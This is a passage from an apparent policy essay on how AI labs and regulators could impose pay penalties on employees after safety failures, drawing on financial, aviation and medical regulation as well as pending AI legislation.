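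A company can also ask a court to order a clawback. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee, but let him keep a large severance package. It sued him in Delaware in August 2020, alleging that he had hidden other relationships. In December 2021 he settled by returning cash and shares worth about $105 million. But a court can act only when somebody brings a case, and a lab whose leaders share the blame for a failure may prefer not to sue.

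### How Britain's Financial Conduct Authority penalizes individuals

At the FCA, different people investigate and decide a case. Investigators can require documents and compel a banker to answer questions. If they think the banker broke the rules, they take the case to the Regulatory Decisions Committee. The committee is part of the FCA, but it has its own legal advisers, and only its chair is an FCA employee. It sends the banker a warning notice with its reasons, considers the banker's written and spoken replies, and then decides.

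The banker has 28 days to take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. The tribunal hears the case afresh, with witnesses, and can consider evidence that the FCA never saw. It can raise a fine, lower it or remove it.

The FCA publishes its method for calculating fines. In most cases against individuals, it starts with a share of what the person earned from the job during the breach, from nothing to 40% depending on how serious the breach was. It then adjusts the figure for the person's behaviour and the need to deter others, and gives a discount for settling early. A similar scale would help a lab explain why an engineer should lose 25% rather than 5%.

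The FCA can also fine a senior manager for a breach in their area if it shows that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI regulator with this power would have reason to look beyond the engineer to whoever was responsible for testing.

In October 2019 Barclays told the FCA in a letter that its then chief executive, Jes Staley, had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA concluded that the letter was misleading and that Staley had recklessly approved it. In October 2023 it announced a £1.8 million fine and a ban from senior posts in finance. Staley took the case to the tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million. It seems to have reduced the fine mainly because Barclays had by then withheld shares that the FCA had counted as income.

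The FCA was a poor judge by Hobbes's standard, because it was deciding whether Staley had misled the FCA itself. The rehearing largely answered this objection, because the tribunal heard evidence from both Staley and Andrew Bailey, who had run the FCA when the letter arrived, and reached its own conclusion. The tribunal does not simply approve the FCA's decisions, and in 2023 it rejected the FCA's attempt to ban three former employees of the bank Julius Baer.

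The process is thorough, but it took more than five and a half years from the letter to the tribunal's ruling. Barclays acted sooner, saying after the FCA announced its decision in 2023 that Staley would lose pay worth £17.8 million, about sixteen times the final fine.

### The American case against Wells Fargo's former executives

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, handles most of a case itself. Its lawyers bring charges, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a result, and the head of the agency makes the final decision. A banker can then challenge the decision in a federal appeals court, but that court reviews the existing record rather than hearing the witnesses again.

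The OCC pursued eleven former Wells Fargo executives over the bank's unauthorised accounts. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, agreed to pay $17.5 million in January 2020, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, agreed to pay $17 million in 2023. Three others fought on:

| Former executive | Fine proposed in 2020 | Fine ordered in January 2025 | Fine after settling in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
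| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for the branch business | $5 million | $10 million | None |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

All three had jobs somewhat like those of a lab's safety staff, because the bank paid them to notice what the sales side was doing wrong. The OCC (2025) found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay between 2013 and 2016.

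The fines rose steeply while the executives contested them. According to Reg Report's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025), the agency first proposed less than a third of what it later ordered Julian to pay. An engineer who saw this might accept a doubtful penalty rather than contest it and risk a larger one. McLinko's lawyer complained to Banking Dive that no judge outside the agency had yet considered the case, and predicted that an independent court would clear McLinko.

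No court got the chance to rule on these penalties. Julian and McLinko appealed, and the OCC (2025) announced settlements with them on 25 April 2025. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* calculates that they paid less than 2% of what the agency had ordered. In July the OCC was still asking an appeals court to uphold Russ Anderson's $10 million fine and her ban from the industry, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*. By October the agency had dropped both the fine and the ban.

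An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that every action in the series had been justified and that the settlement still restricted Russ Anderson's future work. That may be right, and the agency may have just wanted to avoid a risky appeal, but its leadership had also changed with the new administration in January 2025. The outcome changed greatly within months, although the conduct was about a decade old and the evidence was already in. Because the cases settled, outsiders can't tell whether the original fines were too high or the final ones too low.

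The OCC did better against the most senior executives, Stumpf and Tolstedt. Their settlements stood and came to far more than the sums at issue in the three contested cases. But Wells Fargo's directors had announced larger forfeitures for the two in 2016, years before the settlements.

### What SEC v. Jarkesy decided

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the use of in-house proceedings like the OCC's. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors. One of its own administrative law judges heard the case, and the agency ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 civil penalty. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Seventh Amendment gave them the right to a jury trial in federal court.

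The Court relied on the penalty being meant to punish and deter rather than to compensate anyone, and on the charge closely resembling fraud, which juries have tried for centuries. The majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court had let a federal agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace-safety rules. Congress had created those duties, and they had no close equivalent in common law.

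A federal AI regulator's fines could fall on either side of that distinction. A fine for skipping a test that the regulator's technical rules required would be fairly similar to the one in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for lying about the test would resemble the one in *Jarkesy*. A fine for carelessly releasing a model that hurt people would be harder to classify, because juries have long heard negligence cases.

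*Jarkesy* did not end in-house penalties in banking. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Bank Leaders Lose Bid to Fight OCC Case in Federal Court* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court let the OCC continue its administrative case seeking $250,000 each from two executives of a Texas bank that failed in 2013.

An AI regulator could avoid the problem by suing in federal court and accepting a jury. The engineer would get a judge who didn't work for the agency, but the jurors would have to decide, probably after hearing experts from both sides, whether a missing test would have caught a fault in an AI model. The ruling wouldn't prevent a lab's board from cancelling shares under an employment contract, because the Seventh Amendment doesn't govern private companies. The amendment doesn't bind state courts either.

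### Whether AI law reaches an employee's pay

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union penalize the company and do not give a regulator power to cut an employee's pay.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general has to seek the fine in court. If the lab's framework promised the test that the engineer dropped, California could fine the company at most $1 million for that violation, the same amount the lab proposes to take from the engineer alone.

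New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the California law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power in August 2026. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

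These laws could still help whoever decides the engineer's case. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents to regulators, with an analysis of the root cause and the chain of events. If the lab had told the European AI Office that schedule pressure caused the failure, it would struggle to tell its own penalty panel that the engineer had acted alone.

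Congress had three major frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

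All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None appears to cover employees' pay, though the published summaries leave this unclear. A statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties but doesn't say whether individuals could face them.

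The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a "frontier developer", which it defines as an entity, to write and follow a safety framework. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that breaking an emergency order to restrict a model could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and that wilful violations would be crimes. The policy-tracking service PRIA puts the maximum sentence at ten years in prison. Since a company can't go to prison, the prison term must be meant for people. But it applies to defying a government order, which the engineer didn't do, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

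Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A court hearing such a suit might have to establish why the test never ran, but it would be deciding what the company owed the people harmed.

### Capture, politics, expertise and delay

Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise, a problem known as capture. AI companies already try to influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

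People also move between policy work and the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. Such moves are legitimate, and a regulator needs people who understand the field. But officials who hoped to work at a lab would face the same temptation as outside evaluators to spare its executives, and would need a similar cooling-off period.

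Lobbying for a weak law is easier, though, than influencing a single contested ruling if the regulator has to publish its reasons and defend them before a tribunal. Anthropic's draft also drew public criticism within days, and stronger bills followed.

Critics of a federal regulator also worry about political pressure. The July version of FRONTIER puts much of the work under an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and the president can remove the Secretary at any time. An administration could go easy on a friendly company or threaten the executives of an unfriendly one with personal fines. The Wells Fargo settlements show how much a case can change under new leadership, even if nobody interfered improperly.

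Congress could give the decision to a panel whose members serve fixed terms, and courts could check the worst abuses. Under the July bill, for example, a developer that received an emergency order could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. But an appeal protects someone against an unfair penalty much better than it protects the public against a regulator that decides not to act.

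Expertise is scarcer in AI than in banking. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, and SB 53 relies on them to design their own precautions. Among the bills in Congress, SAFE would have the government test models itself, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would use independent verification organizations. For a penalty case, a regulator would need only a few people who could tell whether a test mattered, along with investigators who knew how to question a manager. Financial regulators already have plenty of such investigators.

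Delay is harder to fix. The engineer's shares would probably vest long before a process as slow as Staley's had finished, so the penalty might have to be clawback instead of malus. By then the lab might also have replaced the model, the test and most of the team. The lab could freeze the disputed shares while the regulator worked, but a five-year freeze would be a serious penalty for someone who turned out to be innocent.

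Some of that delay comes from hearings and appeals, which are the main reason to prefer a regulator. Cases move faster when people settle, as Stumpf did. Even so, a slow and expensive process makes much more sense for a chief executive or a very serious failure than for routine cases involving ordinary staff.

A new law would also take time to take effect. Hashim and colleagues note that most of SAFE's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed.

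### Requiring an independent body instead of being one

A regulator could improve decisions about pay penalties without making them itself. It could require every large lab to assign these decisions to a body that leadership doesn't control, with written procedures and a record of its rulings. The regulator would then check the arrangement and fine the lab if leadership had interfered. Bank regulators already set rules about who inside a firm decides on pay penalties.

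Existing AI rules come fairly close to requiring independence in decisions about pay penalties. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice requires companies to keep risk-management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The July version of FRONTIER would require a yearly outside audit of whether a company had followed its safety framework, and would bar an auditor if it or the company had a financial interest in the other. Lawmakers could apply the same financial-interest test to the people who rule on an engineer's pay.

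California may not need a new law to protect a penalty body's independence. SB 53 makes a lab's published framework binding, so if a lab wrote an independent penalty body into its framework and the chief executive then overruled that body, the state could seek a fine. But the lab would first have to choose to include the body in its framework, and the threat of a fine might discourage it.

Outside checks already have substantial political support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Neither demand involves judging individual employees.

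A regulator that only checked the lab's arrangements for pay penalties would need far fewer staff, and the lab could still decide cases within weeks. The lab would be cutting pay under its own contracts, so *Jarkesy* would be less of an obstacle. But if the regulator told the lab to take $1 million from a particular engineer, a court might well treat the order as a government penalty.

The drawback is that a lab could meet the requirements only on paper. It could choose outsiders who were friends of the founders, or let its lawyers decide which messages the panel saw. To catch this, the regulator would have to read some of the case files and speak to the people who had lost pay. In the engineer's case, it would check whether the panel had seen the manager's messages and whether anyone responsible for the launch date had helped choose the panel's members. It wouldn't need to decide whether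 25% was the right figure.

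## Dividing the decision among several bodies

In a case against a banker, the FCA's staff investigate, its Regulatory Decisions Committee rules, and the Upper Tribunal can rehear the whole matter. An AI lab could divide its pay-penalty cases similarly, with one body to find the facts, another to rule and a third to hear appeals.

The best argument for dividing the decision is that each step needs a different mix of knowledge and independence. A single body would have to know the failure in detail and also be independent of everyone involved in it. To find out why the engineer's test never ran, an investigator has to understand the lab's test plans and get people to talk. To rule on the $1 million, directors need less technical knowledge, but they must be able to blame an executive without fearing for their own positions. Someone hearing an appeal can start out knowing very little about AI,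 because both sides can call experts, but should have had no part in the earlier decision.

An investigator who has spent six weeks building a case against an engineer may stop looking for other explanations. A director who comes to the evidence fresh is more likely to ask who set the launch date. Dividing the decision also means that leadership would have to influence several groups to be sure of the outcome it wants. But these protections only work if the later bodies can examine the evidence themselves. If they see only the investigator's summary, leadership needs to influence only the investigator.

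### British banks

British banks already cut pay when risk management fails, so they are the closest comparison. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, revised its pay rules in October 2025. Under its *SYSC 19D Dual-regulated firms Remuneration Code*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces the same rules as if they were its own. In 2026 the FCA proposed more freedom over malus and clawback for fund managers and other firms that the PRA doesn't supervise, but the proposal doesn't cover banks.

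The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) says a bank should name in advance the roles, departments and committees that report, escalate and decide cases. Risk, compliance, internal audit, legal, finance and personnel staff should supply information and contribute to the discussion. Anyone under investigation can make representations, and the bank should freeze the vesting of their awards until it has reached a decision and told them. It should then explain the amount and the reasons in writing. The PRA doesn't mention an appeal.

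At a bank, risk and compliance staff only advise on pay penalties. The remuneration committee, whose members can't hold executive jobs at the bank, prepares the decision. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Governance* rules, the board then formally makes it. This could matter at a lab, because a chief executive who sits on the board might get to vote on a decision the committee had prepared without them.

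When a British banker changes jobs, the new bank often replaces the unvested bonus that the banker gave up by leaving. If the old bank later imposes malus (a reduction or cancellation of unvested pay) on that bonus, the PRA expects the new bank to carry out the ruling without reconsidering it. AI labs have no such arrangement, so a rival could hire the engineer and replace the lost $1 million.

The banks' division of labour has two weaknesses that a lab would probably share. First, the advisers may be at fault themselves. The PRA expects banks to consider penalizing control staff whose failings contributed to the problem, yet those staff also supply the evidence. In the launch-date case, a safety manager who had noticed the missing test and let it pass might be helping the committee to understand what went wrong.

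The other is that penalties tend not to reach senior managers. A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration*, a law firm's briefing, cites a PRA estimate that in 80% of cases where banks had imposed malus on some employees, no senior manager lost any pay over the same incident. Some of those incidents may have been too small or too local to blame on a senior manager. But the PRA thought banks were applying penalties inconsistently up the management chain, even though independent directors were supposed to be in charge.

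The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) responded with a new rule. Under the *PRA Rulebook* (2025), a bank's criteria for cutting pay must cover people whom it is reasonable to hold responsible because of their role or seniority. The bank must consider a cut when someone meets those criteria, but it still doesn't have to make one. It is too early to tell whether the rule has worked, because it applies only to financial years starting after 16 October 2025. A bank that uses the calendar year will make its first bonus awards under it in early 2027.

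Management may also be able to stop a case before the committee sees it. Two respondents to the Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation asked whether a bank had to assess who was accountable after every bad outcome. The regulator's *PS21/25* (2025) left each bank to decide how serious an incident must be to require this assessment. If a lab copied this, its leadership could record the dropped test as a minor lapse, and nobody would examine the launch schedule.

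### American aviation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the safety rules. The NTSB's five members determine the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes, but they can't fine anyone or write regulations. The FAA can fine companies and suspend pilots' licences, and it can decline the NTSB's recommendations.

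In 1974, Congress passed a law separating the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. Congress reasoned that investigators might have to criticize other government agencies and so could not belong to one of them.

An accident in January 2024 shows why it is useful to separate investigation from punishment and regulation. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off because someone at the factory had removed four bolts and nobody had put them back. Boeing had no record of the work. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak supervision by its regulator, the FAA, had contributed. An investigation that set out to find a culprit might have concentrated on the factory workers, and the FAA would have had little reason to fault its own supervision.

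In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. One allegation closely resembles the launch-date case. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, to approve a plane that didn't meet the standards so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule.

American aviation divides the work imperfectly. The FAA, manufacturers and airlines all take part in NTSB investigations because they have technical knowledge the NTSB needs. The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. One of its judges hears the evidence, and its five members can then review the decision. The five members might therefore decide why a plane crashed and later decide whether its pilot should keep flying.

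A lab would also find it hard to copy the purpose of an NTSB investigation. The NTSB looks for causes to help the industry prevent another accident, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A deciding body at a lab would need to use the investigator's findings against individuals, which would make people more careful about what they told the investigator.

One solution would be to hold two inquiries. Safety reviewers could find out quickly what went wrong and promise that nothing said in their interviews would be used against anyone. A penalty investigator could use the same logs and messages but would have to conduct separate interviews.

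### British medicine

The General Medical Council, which keeps the register of doctors who may practise in the United Kingdom, used to both investigate complaints against doctors and run the panels that judged them. This changed after the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients.

A public inquiry led by a judge, Dame Janet Smith, examined how the General Medical Council (GMC) had handled complaints over 23 years. According to The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*, Smith thought the council had focused too much on being fair to doctors and too little on protecting patients. The people who pressed for a separate tribunal therefore mainly wanted to protect the public rather than the accused.

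Smith was particularly worried about the GMC's control over its panel members. As the Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) summarizes it, the GMC would select and train them, give them guidance, audit their decisions and appraise their work. It could also call them in to discuss rulings it disliked, or dismiss them. In the Shipman Inquiry's *Recommendations* (December 2004), Smith said that a body independent of the GMC must take over the hearings and appoint the panels.

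Parliament created such a body in 2008, and it was due to begin work in April 2011. A new government abolished it before it heard a case, having decided that its benefits didn't justify its cost (Pearl, 2016, *A unique regulatory model for doctors*). The GMC instead set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service in 2012, with David Pearl as its first chair. The service is part of the GMC, but its staff and decisions are kept separate from those of the investigators. Each tribunal has three members, including at least one doctor and one person from outside the profession, and the service publishes decisions from public hearings.

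Later reviews have been fairly favourable. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in the United Kingdom, concluded in 2014 that the service was not fully separate from the GMC but had made hearings highly independent. *Safer care for all* (2022) counted the separation of investigation from judgment among the principles established by the Shipman report.

There is less evidence that the change affected results. In Pearl's figures, 27% of hearings ended with the doctor struck off the register in 2011, before the service existed, and 30% did in 2015. The share of doctors whom panels found fit to practise, including those given only a warning, fell from 23% to 18%. The mix of cases may have changed, so these figures aren't conclusive. The old panels may also have been fairly independent already. In a 2011 email reproduced in the Gosport Independent Panel's *Appendix 1*, the GMC's chief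 executive said that he did not choose panel members and was frustrated that the council could not challenge their decisions.

At the end of 2015, Parliament let the GMC appeal to the High Court against tribunal rulings that it thought too lenient to protect the public. Its best-known appeal concerned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. In 2017 a tribunal suspended her for a year rather than strike her off, partly because other failures at the hospital had contributed to the death. The GMC appealed, and the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August 2018, holding that the High Court should not have overridden the tribunal's judgment.

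Many doctors saw the appeal as an attempt to hold one person responsible for a hospital's failures. In June of that year, the government had agreed to remove the General Medical Council's right of appeal, but the council was still using it in 2025. For an AI lab, the case is a reason not to let whoever brings a charge appeal a lenient ruling, especially if leadership has any say in who brings it.

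### The launch-date case in a divided process

Suppose the lab has written a divided process into its share plan, and a colleague reports the dropped test.

Compliance staff gather the logs, because they already have access and know where to look. On the same day they preserve the test plans, messages and release approvals, and freeze the unvested shares of the engineer, the manager and anyone who approved the schedule. They send a complete copy of the records to an outside investigator before leadership can edit or withhold anything. Executives could still have the most important exchanges in person or on private phones, so the investigator can't rely on documents alone.

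The independent directors chose the investigator, an employment lawyer, before anyone knew of the failure. The lawyer interviews the engineer, the manager and the executives who set the date. An outside evaluator reports in writing only on whether the skipped test would have caught the fault. Safety staff explain how often teams skip such tests but don't recommend a penalty.

Leadership could do the most damage by limiting what the lawyer may investigate. If the chief executive's office asks only why the engineer failed to run the test, the lawyer can produce a thorough and accurate report that never mentions the launch date. A short deadline or a small budget would have much the same effect. The share plan should set a minimum scope for every investigation: who set the deadline, who knew that the test had not run, and who approved the release. It should also let the lawyer widen the inquiry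 without permission and tell the directors if anyone refuses access.

Suppose the lawyer finds a message in which the manager wrote that the date would not move and the team should drop whatever it had to. The lawyer also learns that the manager had approved two earlier omissions. The remuneration committee, made up of independent directors, reads the report and the underlying messages, hears from both employees and decides the penalties. It might take 5% of the engineer's shares, or $200,000, instead of the proposed $1 million, and 25% of the manager's. It must also state in writing how much the executives lose, or why it penalized none of them.

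An outside arbitrator hears any appeal and is the only person who can reverse the committee's decision. The chief executive can't cancel the manager's penalty or reinstate the engineer's. But an appeal by the engineer wouldn't change a ruling that was too lenient on the executives, and the executives would be unlikely to appeal it themselves. The lab could let a body such as the LTBT or the SSC refer such a ruling to the arbitrator. That body would have to exclude any member who had approved the release.

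Leadership could still get around the process in two ways. It could cancel out the manager's penalty with a large new share award the following year. The committee could prevent this if every award to a penalized employee needed its approval for the next few years. Leadership could also dismiss the engineer, who would normally lose all $4 million of unvested shares. To prevent that loss, the plan would have to say that an employee dismissed over an incident loses no more for it than the committee or the arbitrator has ordered.

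### Delay, cost and shared responsibility

Several bodies usually take longer to reach a decision than one. The NTSB took about 17 months to report on the Boeing panel. The medical tribunals' hearings lasted 7.9 days on average in Pearl's figures, after the GMC had finished investigating. A lab can save some time by having the evaluator and the lawyer work at the same time, and freezing the shares stops them from vesting in the meantime. But a freeze doesn't help when a failure comes to light late. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's analysis, 70% of bad outcomes at banks emerged within four years of the decisions behind them, and fewer than half within three. By then, many of an AI engineer's shares would have vested.

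Delay also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Banks can release part of a frozen award once they are certain they won't need to reduce that part. The proposed penalty for the engineer was $1 million, so a lab could likewise release the other $3 million of shares without waiting for the decision.

The first independent tribunal for British doctors was abandoned because of its cost, and a lab's directors would probably object to the cost too. If the lawyer, the evaluator and the arbitrator together cost $300,000 a case, 53 cases a year would cost about $16 million. A large lab could afford that, but spending $300,000 to decide a $20,000 penalty would be absurd. The full process makes sense for large sums and for cases where an employee blames a superior, and compliance staff could handle the rest.

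But sorting the cases gives those staff a lot of power. The GMC received about 10,000 complaints a year in the period Pearl describes, while the tribunals heard 239 new cases in 2015. In 2003, the GMC's administrative staff closed 65% of complaints themselves. The Shipman Inquiry wanted an independent commissioner to review decisions made at the investigation stage. A lab could ask an outsider to read a sample of its closed cases each year, especially those involving a senior manager.

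A more serious objection is that nobody may take responsibility for the result. The lawyer can say the directors chose the penalty, the directors can say they followed the lawyer's report, and the arbitrator can say the directors deserved deference. Written reasons at each stage help. Medical tribunals explain their findings on the facts, on whether the doctor is fit to practise and on the sanction, so a doctor can see which finding to challenge. Written reasons help less with omissions. If nobody examined the launch schedule, each body can plausibly say that was someone else's job. The lab would do better to make the committee answerable for the whole case and require it to send back an incomplete report.

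Critics may also expect the outer bodies simply to approve what the inner ones have done. Directors who receive a 200-page report from a respected lawyer will be reluctant to reject it, and an arbitrator who reads only the file has little basis for disagreeing. But the medical tribunals found 44 of 239 doctors fit to practise in 2015, although the GMC had thought each case strong enough to bring. They could disagree with the GMC because they heard the witnesses themselves. An arbitrator should be able to question the manager too, at least when the engineer disputes what the manager said. That would add days to the appeal, but otherwise the arbitrator would have to trust the lawyer's account of the conversation on which the case depends.

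## Whether it matters who appoints, pays and can remove the deciding body

Someone has to choose and pay the arbitrator who questions the manager in the launch-date case, and decide whether to hire the same person again. People disagree about how much it matters who does this. One view is that a lab mainly needs honest and capable people, who will rule fairly whoever pays them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies largely on having such people. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting its five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

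The opposing view is that a conflict of interest can distort the judgment of honest people without their noticing. If that is right, picking honest people isn't enough, and the rules on appointment, pay and removal have to protect the decision.

### What an honest ruling could cost

A member of the deciding body who owns shares in the lab could lose money by being honest, as could a risk evaluator paid in shares. For example, if a member held $20 million of the lab's shares and publicly finding a serious safety failure cut the share price by 1%, the finding would cost that member $200,000. A member with a fixed fee and no shares would lose nothing. Some insiders at AI labs have holdings on roughly this scale. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team until the company disbanded it, acknowledged in court that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American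 Bazaar (2026).

This calculation leaves out the cost of a later disaster. If hiding the failure added five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 40%, hiding it would cost the shareholder an expected $400,000, twice as much as the honest finding. Owning shares would then be a reason to tell the truth, but only for a member who expected to still own them when the accident happened. A member who planned to sell within a few months would still do better by keeping quiet.

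It also leaves out whether the member's contract will be renewed. Suppose the member without shares earns $300,000 a year and hopes to stay for another five years, but needs the chief executive's approval to do so. A ruling the chief executive dislikes would put $1.5 million at risk, far more than the shareholder's $200,000. Paying the deciding body in cash therefore does little to make it independent if leadership can remove its members.

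Concern for reputation could make someone more or less willing to impose pay penalties. Several studies reviewed in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* (Huang, Lim and Ng, 2019) found that directors' reputations suffered after financial misconduct at their companies, though others found little effect. But a director who blocks the pay that executives want may also get fewer invitations to join other boards. Someone deciding pay penalties at a lab could worry both about taking part in a cover-up and about becoming known as someone founders shouldn't appoint.

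Many people would give up $200,000 rather than sign a false finding. The arithmetic shows only how much they would lose, so estimating how often people refuse to sign requires evidence from real decisions.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator every year. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different way of hiring the auditors. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

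The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The rules already limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. Even so, 29% of audits in this group falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The going price for an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

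Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor's flat fee came from a central pool and was high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they realised the regulator would now receive truthful reports. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

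Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that had not hired them. Differences in character can't explain why the same person reported more honestly for one plant than for another, which suggests that good character is not enough. The result also suggests that a lab could get better decisions from the people already available.

However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. AI labs could copy some parts much more easily than others. Several labs could pay into a common fund that assigned an arbitrator to each case at random, so that no lab could choose its judge or drop one it disliked. Checking the arbitrator's accuracy would be harder. An agency can return to the same factory a week or two later and measure again, but no instrument can measure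 whether a manager's message amounted to an order. If the repeat visits produced most of the improvement in Gujarat, a lab that copied only the appointments and the fees would gain much less.

A lab could get part of the benefit by having a second arbitrator decide a random fifth of cases from the same evidence, without telling the first which ones. Reasonable people differ about fault, so one disagreement would prove nothing, but repeated comparisons would eventually show if an arbitrator was regularly easier on executives than other arbitrators were.

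The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over either. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the existing audits were unreliable, so the audits had a lot of room to improve. A retired judge or a former central banker has more reputation to lose than an auditor selling cheap reports, and would probably start out more honest.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

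Company boards are a closer comparison, because directors have to judge a chief executive who may have helped to choose them. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) examined American companies in S&P's large, medium and small company indexes from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of a board's directors had joined after the chief executive took office.

When the share of these later arrivals on the board was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor company performance and the chief executive's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. The chief executive's pay was also higher, but it did not depend more on results.

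Directors who had joined under the current chief executive were associated with weak oversight even if they counted as independent under the usual definitions. Oversight was stronger where more of the independent directors had joined before the chief executive. A lab that fills its remuneration committee with directors who meet Nasdaq's definition of independence may therefore get less protection than it expects.

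Companies with compliant boards might differ from others in ways that also explain these results. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock-exchange rules that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. Because the new directors joined under the sitting chief executive, a reform meant to strengthen boards raised the share of directors who arrived after the chief executive took office. The results mostly held up. A remaining weakness is that the researchers had to count any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as forced out, because companies often disguise dismissals as resignations.

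At a lab that its founder still runs, such as Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has led from the start, nearly every other director will have joined after the chief executive. But when a director joined matters in the study only because chief executives usually influence appointments, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected three of Anthropic's directors. The study is therefore little evidence of how those three would treat Amodei. It does support having someone other than the chief executive choose the people who will judge him or her.

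*The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that directors who are close to management seem to promote innovation, because managers who feel secure are more willing to take risks on research. That could well be good for an AI lab's products, but a body that decides pay penalties must sometimes make an executive feel less secure.

Huang and colleagues applied the same measure to clawback policies between 2007 and 2013, when most American companies could choose whether to have one. They compared each non-financial company with itself over time. A company was about 12 percentage points less likely to adopt a clawback when the share of later arrivals on its board was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger if at least one of those directors sat on the pay committee, and also if the company had recently corrected its accounts and so seemed more likely to have to use the policy.

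Boards of listed companies no longer have that choice for accounting errors. A clause covering safety failures is still voluntary, though, and a lab's directors might avoid adopting one for the same reasons.

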